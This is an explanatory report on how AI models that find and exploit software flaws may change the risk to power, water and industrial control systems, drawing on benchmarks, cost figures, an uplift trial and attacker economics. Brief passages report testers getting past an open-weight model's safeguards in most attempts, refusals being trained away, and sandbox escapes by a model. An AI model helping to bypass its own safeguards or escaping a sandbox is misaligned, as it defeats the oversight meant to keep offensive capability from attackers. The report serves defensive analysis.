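# AI-assisted exploit development and attacks on power grids, nuclear facilities and large firms

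## Industrial control systems and the stages of an attack on them

AI-assisted exploit development is the use of AI models to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Defenders do this to get flaws fixed, and attackers do it to break in. Finding and exploiting flaws used to take scarce specialists a long time, but AI has greatly reduced the effort required. Power stations, waterworks, pipelines and factories all run on software, much of it old. Whether AI puts these essential services at greater risk depends largely on how big a part software flaws play in attacks that cause physical harm.

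In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write exploit scripts against the small computers that run industrial machinery. The agencies thought the attackers were probably scouting and preparing for later disruption. In November the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, described AI-enabled threats to such equipment as "no longer hypothetical" in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The coalition was arguing for new government policy, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the two warnings agree that attackers have started to use AI tools.

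### Flaws, exploits and a water plant

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that is unknown to the maker and has no fix yet. A *known vulnerability* is a published one, usually with a fix that many owners have not installed.

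In industry, known flaws may matter more than zero-days, though zero-days get most of the attention. The scripts described in the agencies' August warning relied on known flaws.

A plant that supplies a town's drinking water uses two kinds of computer systems. Its office staff use *information technology* (IT), the office computers, servers and networks that handle data such as email, billing and maintenance records. The plant itself runs on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

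The *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs) among the tanks are small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves, breakers and machines. One of them reads the chlorine level in the water, compares it with a target, speeds up or slows down the dosing pump, and reads the level again, a cycle called a control loop. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency, gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Operators in the control room monitor and command all the controllers through a *supervisory control system* (SCADA). The *safety system* is equipment separate from normal control that brings the process to a safe state when limits are passed. If the chlorine climbs too high, it stops the dosing pump, even if the controller is commanding it to run.

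Decades ago the plant side would have been isolated, running on specialised hardware that had little in common with an office computer. According to NIST, cheap standard networking ended that isolation because companies wanted production data in the office and remote access for maintenance. Our water plant now has a connection between its two halves, and perhaps another for the contractor who services the pumps. How much risk these connections create depends on *segmentation*, dividing a network so that a break-in at one part does not give access to the rest. The worst case is an *exposed device*, which anybody can reach directly from the internet.

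### From a flaw to physical harm

Suppose someone wants to harm the town through its water plant. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) gives the standard account of what this takes, adapting a model that Lockheed Martin analysts built for office networks. It splits the campaign into two halves. The first is an intrusion that looks much like espionage. In the second, the attacker develops, tests and delivers a physical effect. In more detail, the steps are roughly as follows.

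The attacker finds a flaw in software the plant uses, then writes an exploit that works reliably. These are the two steps that AI has made much easier.

Next the attacker needs a way to reach a machine that has the flaw. This may not require an exploit. Assante and Lee point out that an intruder with a valid login can simply log in.

*OT Threat Landscape 2026*, a summary by the industrial security company Dragos, says that most OT incidents begin outside the OT network. The intruder therefore usually still has to cross from the office side to the plant side. A well-segmented plant has several layers to get through, and each gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. An exposed device lets the attacker skip most of this work.

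The next stage, which has no real counterpart in office hacking, is learning how the plant works. An intruder can see many labelled pumps, valves and readings in the supervisory system without knowing which of them matter or how the safety system and the operators will respond to an attack. Two water plants can use the same controllers but be wired, programmed and staffed quite differently. Assante and Lee argue that an attacker who wants to cause serious and predictable damage must have intimate knowledge of the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety design, and must test the attack on similar equipment. A long time can therefore pass between the break-in and any attempt at harm.

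The attacker then has to cause an effect, and some effects are much harder to cause than others. Assante and Lee rate simply disrupting the control system as far easier than making the process misbehave in a way the attacker has designed. Making a plant deliver unsafe water while every screen shows normal readings, for example, takes much more engineering than taking the plant offline for an afternoon, and the attacker also has to get past the safety system.

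Finally, the effect has to last. Operators notice trouble, take over by hand and restore their systems from backups, so a short disruption may never affect the public. But in a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, almost a fifth of facilities needed more than a month to recover fully from an incident. Old equipment slows recovery further, since a plant may hold only a few spares of a model that is no longer made.

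Real attacks are less orderly than this. Some harm is accidental, because industrial equipment can react badly to network traffic it wasn't built to handle. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that even a failed attack could disrupt essential operations. An attacker can therefore cause an outage by accident without understanding the plant, but planning one requires that understanding.

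An attacker can also stop production without reaching the plant side. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists four ways in which cyber attacks have halted physical operations. The attack may disable the OT itself. The owner may shut the process down as a precaution because they no longer trust it while intruders are in the office network. The process may depend on an office computer that has stopped working. Or the attack may be on a supplier or customer. Historically, the first three each accounted for about 30 per cent of cases and the last for about 10, so in well over half of these stoppages the attacker did not disable any OT. The split is rough, and the report does not update it for 2025 because victims now disclose so little.

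Most intrusions still stop early. In the SANS survey, one in five industrial organisations had an incident in 2025, and nearly 40 per cent of incidents disrupted operations. Far fewer cases appear in the public record, where Ginter and colleagues found only 57 attacks worldwide in 2025 with physical consequences, including production delays, down from 76 the year before. Peterson's commentary on that count, *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (2026), calls the total very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

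These figures don't fit together well. Taken at face value, the survey implies that about 8 per cent of industrial organisations had their operations disrupted in a single year, which would surely come to far more than 57. Part of the gap must come from definitions, since a survey respondent can count a minor interruption as a disruption. Another part arises because Ginter and colleagues count only incidents that became public and that they could confirm with high confidence. They say their total is too low, so 57 is best read as a minimum. Neither source suggests that a typical break-in causes physical harm.

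Exploit development is only one part of an attack, and the other parts still take work even if that one becomes almost effortless. How much easier exploit development helps attackers depends on whether a shortage of exploits was holding them back, and there is some reason to doubt that it was. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) reports that attackers actively exploit 4 per cent of vulnerabilities, which suggests they already had more flaws than they could use. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* attributes most failures to owners' inability to see what is happening in their own networks, rather than to zero-days.

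But the other 96 per cent may have gone unused because turning a flaw into a working exploit took too much skilled labour. If so, reducing that labour would change a lot. AI also helps with tasks other than developing exploits. *SoK*, a survey of AI and critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists scouting, deceiving staff and coordinating the steps of an attack among the tasks that AI can speed up.

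### Why OT is different, and slow to patch

When a software maker publishes a fix, an office can often install it automatically within days and only has to restart its computers. Our water plant can't do this, mostly for reasons other than carelessness.

NIST puts the usual lifetime of IT components at three to five years and of OT components at 10 to 15, with some systems running for more than 20. A controller bought in 2008 may still work well years after its maker stopped issuing fixes for it. It may also lack the memory to run modern security software, and some old devices have no encryption or password protection.

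When a fix exists, NIST recommends that both the vendor and the owner test it thoroughly before installing it. A patch that slows a water plant's chlorine controller or changes its behaviour could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Installation may also have to wait, because many industrial processes run continuously and owners have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Sometimes only one vendor can support the equipment, and the owner may lose that support by adding another company's security product without permission.

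An office's first priority is keeping its data confidential and correct, and it can tolerate a little downtime. In a plant, human safety comes first and keeping the process running comes next, so NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Locking users out after several wrong passwords makes sense in a billing department, but in a plant it could keep an operator from stopping a pump.

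As a result, a known vulnerability in OT can stay usable for years, whereas one in office software loses value to attackers as owners install the fix. The problem is most severe at organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching, which might be called *trailing-edge organisations*. They include many small utilities.

Plants have one protection that offices lack, because part of the system lies outside the software. The dosing pump in our plant can push only so much chlorine per minute, whatever speed the controller sets. The storage tank holds some hours' supply of treated water. A spring-loaded relief valve opens under pressure without a command from the controller, and an operator can close another valve by hand. NIST counts full human control, or manual mode, as one of the three basic ways to run a control system.

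How long a real plant could run under manual control is less certain. In a SANS survey that The IT Nerd (2026) cites in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15 per cent of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. In Russia in 2025, attackers twice knocked out the national systems that track animal products. Ginter and colleagues report that some meat plants kept working with printed certificates, while others were so automated that they had no manual method to return to and their lines stopped for days.

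### Who attacks, and what they want

Attackers fall into three broad groups by aim: states, criminals who want money, and activists. (Insiders and opportunists exist too, and can turn up alongside any of them.)

States employ professionals, who often want information or access they can keep for a later crisis. Assante and Lee think spying is often more valuable to an attacker than destruction. In the Havex campaign, one of their two case studies, intruders gathered data from thousands of sites around the world over at least three years. States are also the most likely attackers to have the patience and money for the later stages, which involve studying the industrial process and testing the attack. Even so, Peterson counts only three state attacks among the 57 physical incidents of 2025, down from six the year before.

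Ginter and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. They argue that an expensive zero-day loses its value soon after its first use, because defenders study it and patch the flaw, so a sensible state uses the cheapest tool that will do the job and saves the better ones. The argument is plausible, but a year with few or no attacks could never count as evidence against it, and the report's publisher sells industrial security equipment.

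Criminals mostly use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They caused 23 of the 57 incidents, and probably most of the 20 or so with no known attacker, since activists would normally have claimed theirs. Dragos tracked 119 ransomware groups that hit more than 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025. A stopped production line puts pressure on the owner to pay. Locking the office computers is often enough to stop the line, so these groups can usually skip the difficult step of learning how the plant works.

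Activists want attention. They are typically amateurs who lack the money or organisation to build advanced tools, and they tend to attack whatever is easy to reach. In 2025, activists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through equipment that was exposed to the internet. Peterson attributes 11 of that year's incidents to activists, up from one in 2024, but he adds that percentages are no use for analysis when the numbers are this small.

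Types of attacker are getting harder to tell apart. Some activist groups now have a government's approval or support, and the SANS Institute notes that more capable attackers have posed as activists to hide who they are. It also describes groups that only break in and pass the access on to others. A water company that finds an intruder in its office network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is a spy, someone planning to demand a ransom, or a broker who has not yet passed on the access.

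## How far AI has cut the cost of finding and exploiting software flaws

In early 2026 the best AI models could find software flaws but could rarely write exploits for them. That changed in April, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too risky for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Much of the evidence on falling costs comes from this model and a rival model that has since nearly caught up with it. Almost all of the evidence concerns ordinary software, such as browsers and operating systems, rather than the controllers in a water plant.

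### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's own researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), published the first results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

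They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the middle of the scale once, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

In longer searches the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This evidence is anecdotal, with no count of the overnight attempts that failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners. The model also failed at times. For example, it found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers apart but couldn't build a working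 exploit from it.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details. They published digital fingerprints of some findings, which will let others confirm later that the team already had them.

Better evidence came in May from two academic benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One benchmark tests whether a model can write a complete exploit for each of 41 since-patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21, and no other model succeeded on any under the same conditions. The other benchmark has 898 flaws from a wider range of software. With a two-hour limit and some of the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited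 15. Anthropic ran the tests of its own Claude models, though the makers of the Chrome benchmark checked the results on that benchmark.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, nearly all of which measure exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch was much less sure that the model was a leap in *finding* flaws. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching.

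Results from the data-transfer program curl support that reading. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model is better at discovery mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. So finding flaws had probably become cheap some time before April, and Mythos Preview mainly added the ability to exploit them.

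Later models have brought smaller gains. Epoch rates Mythos 5, released in June, as modestly better than the Preview. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 improves flaw discovery again.

### Candidates, confirmed flaws, exploits and fixes

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 400 of these in its own systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Outsiders cannot audit the total, because most partners were searching their own private code.

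Counts like this one are easy to misread because people use "flaw" to mean several things. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) separate them in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. A *candidate* is a possible flaw that a model has flagged. A *confirmed flaw* is one that the software's maintainers, or the responsible security team, accept as real. Many confirmed flaws are useless to an attacker, and a usable one may need to be combined with others to produce a *working exploit*. An *accepted fix* is a change that the maintainers have reviewed and shipped.

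Anthropic's published figures for its scan of open-source software show the count falling at each stage from detection to repair. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the candidates with those ratings. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so nearly two in five of the candidates checked did not merit the model's rating. Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

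By 2 November the list had grown to 37,966 candidates. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them, leaving more than 31,000 unchecked, and had confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent of those checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck doubts the 94 per cent figure. It points to the many duplicate and withdrawn entries, and to curl, whose maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as minor. But those 34 came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to maintainers. A poor rate for raw reports does not rule out a high rate for candidates that professionals have reviewed.

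VulnCheck also stresses that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 fixes. That figure understates the whole programme because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 patched out of 5,087 open-source flaws. The ledger already had 5,087 entries marked as disclosed on 2 November, so some of the apparent rise from 217 to 629 may come from better counting of fixes. By either count, maintainers are fixing flaws far more slowly than the models are finding them.

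### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on one security-focused operating system for less than $20,000 in total, and it found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Their several hundred runs on a popular video-processing program cost about $10,000.

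These are computing costs, and people still have to check the results. Pesoli and colleagues write the cost of one confirmed flaw as

C = (G + V) / (N × p)

where G is the cost of generating candidates, V the cost of validating them, N the number of candidates and p the share that prove to be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs $20,000 and yields 100 candidates, that checking each takes five hours at $100 an hour, and that 90 are real. Each confirmed flaw then costs about $780. If the AI became free, it would still cost about $560, because most of the money goes on human time. This is why a lower false-alarm rate can matter more than a lower price per run.

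Defenders also need someone to write, test and ship a fix for every flaw they want to close. An attacker can stop at the first working exploit, but it must succeed against real targets, often on the first attempt and without alerting anyone.

Those demands help explain the prices that specialists used to command. Pesoli and colleagues note that in 2024 one broker was offering up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5 million to $7 million for one that worked on iPhones. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that Anthropic put the cost of a reliable attack on Chrome at $20.40 with a light version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). The two figures for Chrome aren't directly comparable, because the broker's price bought exclusive use of a secret, dependable exploit, whereas $20.40 is the computing bill for one success.

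Mythos Preview was expensive. Anthropic's launch page for *Project Glasswing* lists it at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Opus 4.6. But models of a given ability soon get cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of cyber tasks that both models in a pair could always solve. The average task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released five months later.

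### How soon everyone has it

DeepSeek V4-Pro is an *open-weight model*, one that anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's control. An attacker who uses a closed model such as Claude has to get past its refusals and may lose the account. If the attacker runs a downloaded model instead, the developer can't see how it is used, and the attacker can train the refusals away.

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using 70 tasks and a set of simulated company networks. The tasks ranged from puzzles for technically minded beginners to work for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the leading open-weight model at the time, matched closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and one from just under seven months earlier in the networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI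 considers the network result weaker because it had only a few networks, and it warned that the gap might widen again after Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

The gap between closed and open-weight models has stayed small, at least for exploit writing. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, initially for trusted partners only. The announcement came about four months after Mythos Preview, and Z.ai later released the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found it close to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome benchmark and Mythos Preview in 56. It also reports that on a harder test, which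 required complete control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about releasing such models, so it stands to benefit from this finding. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

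In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first open-weight one, GLM-5.3, came out less than three months later. In October, more than a month after its weights were released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Attackers may still have used it, since a month is a short time and victims can rarely tell which model wrote an exploit.

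### Whether AI makes novices dangerous

A model that can write exploits doesn't necessarily turn an unskilled person into a capable attacker. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, and is best measured with a randomised trial. AISI commissioned one from RAND, an American research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recruited 157 people of differing skill and gave half of them access to AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants worked through three simulated attacks from beginning to end, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

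AI made little measurable difference. Access to AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and trained participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the differences, including those in speed, were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

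The novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI did more to get them started and keep them motivated than to help them all the way through. The AI's refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those who did needed three or more further attempts.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. With fewer than 80 people in each group, divided further by skill, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Where nearly everyone fails, the trial can't show whether AI helps a little.

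Participants in the trial also used models older than Opus 4.6, namely OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.6 itself almost never built an exploit unaided, so the participants had to do most of the difficult work themselves. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it later found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even if the length had only doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown about fivefold between the end of the trial and December 2026.

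The trial is a fair guide to what a chatbot did for beginners in 2025. Only a repeat with current models would show whether beginners can now have AI do the whole job. The finding about persistence may hold for longer, since a beginner still has to choose a target and keep going when the first attempt fails.

### A criminal zero-day

On 11 May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers over the web, but only for attackers who already had a valid username and password.

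Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which issued a fix, and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began. The criminals had also made mistakes that probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google had "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the criminals had used its own Gemini model. Its published evidence is mainly about the writing. The code had tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and an official-looking severity score that the model had made up, all of which is good evidence that AI wrote the script. The evidence that AI also found the flaw is more indirect. The flaw was a mistaken assumption that the developer had built into the program's logic, and current models are good at spotting such mistakes.

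Google saw more routine use of AI by states. One group linked to North Korea sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked, which gave it a larger stock of exploits than it could have managed by hand.

### Twice as many flaws, and few of them exploited

The number of publicly recorded software flaws has risen sharply, as expected if AI has made them much easier to find. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Some of the growth is because more organisations can now issue official CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

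Attackers have used very few of these flaws. VulnCheck lists flaws that attackers have exploited in practice. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that the company added 495 in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the flaws published in that time. The share was 2.7 per cent in late 2023, and in November VulnCheck still put it at about 1.4 per cent. Dragos's figure of 4 per cent probably covers a different set of flaws, since Dragos follows industrial systems. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, or 1.3 per cent, so these were no more likely to be exploited than others.

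This finding is good evidence that not every new flaw leads to a new attack, and it fits the suggestion that attackers already had more flaws than they could use. VulnCheck sells advice on which flaws to fix first, so the finding suits its business, but the counts are fairly straightforward.

However, if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number exploited still rises as the total grows. If 1.4 per cent held for all 100,222 flaws, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 by mid-November. VulnCheck added 884 to its list in all of 2025, according to its report on that year. The percentage is also rough, because the list includes older flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting. Zero Day Clock refuses to divide the number of exploited flaws by the total for similar reasons.

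A bigger problem is that most of the evidence isn't in yet, either about the autumn's flaws or about what attackers have done since GLM-5.3 became available. Zero Day Clock had 57,883 flaws on record for the first eight months of 2026, so roughly two-fifths of the mid-November total arrived in the last 11 weeks. Garrity found that half of exploited flaws take more than 80 days after publication to reach VulnCheck's list. He says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up.

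The share also doesn't measure how often attackers use each flaw. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, according to a summary by the security company Tenable, up from 20 per cent in the 2025 edition. This shows that a small number of flaws can do a great deal of damage. Most of those breaches probably happened before Mythos Preview existed, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

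Attackers are getting faster too. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In November VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, and set up decoy copies of it in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks came within a day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days. Attackers could automate such attacks before AI, so the speed alone doesn't prove that they used it. Meanwhile, the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to install a fix, 11 days longer than the year before.

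## How cheaper exploits change which targets are worth attacking

An attacker with cheap exploits still has to choose whom to attack, and most criminals choose by expected profit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce that choice to an equation:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

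The attacker pays the cost of developing the exploit only once, whether it works on ten victims or ten million. Profit per victim is what the attacker keeps after the expense of handling that victim, such as negotiating a ransom.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a niche product has 10,000 users and an attacker expects to make $5 from each, or $50,000 in total. If the exploit costs $100,000, the attacker loses $50,000. If AI cuts that cost to $5,000, the attacker makes a profit of $45,000. The product is now worth attacking, even though its security and its users' wealth haven't changed. The number of victims the attacker needs to break even has fallen from 20,000 to 1,000.

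The $5 must be an average over all users, including those the attacker never reaches and those who refuse to pay. If the attacker collected only a tenth of the expected money, even the cheap exploit would at best break even.

Fixed costs help explain why attackers have mostly gone after popular software, even though it is better protected. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues point out. An obscure product could therefore be full of easy flaws and still be fairly safe. In May 2025, when AI models could find simple flaws in little-used software but were worse than human experts at anything hard, they expected obscure products to lose that protection first. The models released since April 2026 can also exploit popular software, so the fixed cost has fallen for both.

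AI may also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware groups usually treat every victim alike, because finding out what each would pay most to protect takes too much labour. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues gave AI models half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and one model found blackmail material without human help. The cheapest suitable models could search the whole collection for passwords and other secrets for $60 to $100. Errors matter little in this kind of work, because if a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail on flaws the AI model imagined, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income.

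Some older evidence suggests that fixed costs hold attackers back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argued that attackers who already have a working exploit will put off building another. They tested this on two million attack signatures and found, as predicted, that mass attackers tended to exploit only one flaw per version of a program, preferred flaws that were simple to use, and were slow to take up new ones. If building an exploit now takes very little money or effort, attackers have much less reason to wait.

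### Why most weak targets go unharmed

The equation leaves out some costs that cheap exploits don't reduce. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had earlier asked why most people neglect basic security yet suffer no regular harm. Herley argued in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attacker who wants money must make more on average than they spend, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones. Attackers skip targets that aren't worth the effort, however weak those targets are. There are also too few attackers to target everyone. Even if there were two million of them, Herley calculated, the internet's two billion users at the time would have outnumbered them a thousand to one.

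*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally let an attacker into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

Herley distinguishes attacks that scale, such as mass email, where doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, from attacks that need work on each victim. In the second kind, the attacker has to pick victims carefully without being able to see which ones will be profitable. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, they have to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest, which is very hard.

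Attackers can also break into many computers without making much money from them. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million from it.

Ransomware has since made it much easier to turn access into money, at least when the victim is an organisation that must keep operating. AI may weaken the other limits too. A language model can cheaply do the research that each victim requires, so some attacks that Herley classed as unscalable may now scale. His basic condition still holds, though. Even if exploits and research are free, an attacker who wants money will pass over a target that has none.

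### Small utilities and the shortage of skilled attackers

The term "trailing-edge organisations" comes from *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). They argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has been these organisations' main protection. Before AI, most stages of an attack needed a skilled person, and many people with those skills could earn a comfortable living in software instead. There were far more vulnerable organisations than attackers had time for, so a badly defended company could go years without a serious attack, and its managers could reasonably conclude that they didn't need to spend more on security. If AI does most of the work of an attack, the shortage of skilled people no longer protects these organisations.

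A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. In the same year intruders stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. The company had received a warning about the flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. It had also failed to act in time on an earlier audit, which recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's equipment.

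This evidence shows that slow patching is common, even at large companies, though the survey figure may overstate the problem a little, since a small business can have automatic updates and no written policy. The evidence does less to explain why so few badly defended organisations come to harm. According to Murphy and Stone, North Korea was behind WannaCry and Chinese state attackers were behind the Equifax theft, so neither case involved criminals deciding that a weak target had become worth their time. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage. Murphy and Stone rely on indirect signs of the labour shortage, such as the ransomware group Conti advertising for skilled staff.

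Herley's work suggests instead that many weak organisations are safe because attackers would make little money from them. If labour was the main limit, AI should increase attacks on small organisations of every kind, but if low profit was, the increase should fall mostly on those that can pay or can't bear an interruption. Both limits have probably mattered, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

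Small utilities are exposed under either explanation. Many are trailing-edge organisations, so they benefited from the shortage of attackers. A utility may not be rich, but it has a strong reason to pay quickly because its customers need water or power every day. Some utilities use specialised software with few other customers. Suppose 200 of them share a billing program and a criminal expects to make an average of $300 from each, after allowing for the many that would refuse to pay. The $60,000 total is too little to justify a $100,000 exploit but more than enough to justify a $5,000 one.

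The criminal in this example only wants to lock the billing computers, but an attack on the office can still stop the plant. Cheaper exploits will therefore most likely lead to more ransomware in small utilities' offices, which will sometimes interrupt service. Deliberately damaging equipment would still require knowledge of the plant, and would rarely earn a criminal anything extra.

### What states get from cheaper exploits

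Carlini, Nasr and colleagues leave states out of their equation on the grounds that a state already has all the resources it needs. The equation would also fit states poorly, because a state usually wants disruption, or leverage in a later crisis, and neither has a market price. According to a summary of research from Harvard's Belfer Center, the benefits of cyber operations are "highly situational and subjective".

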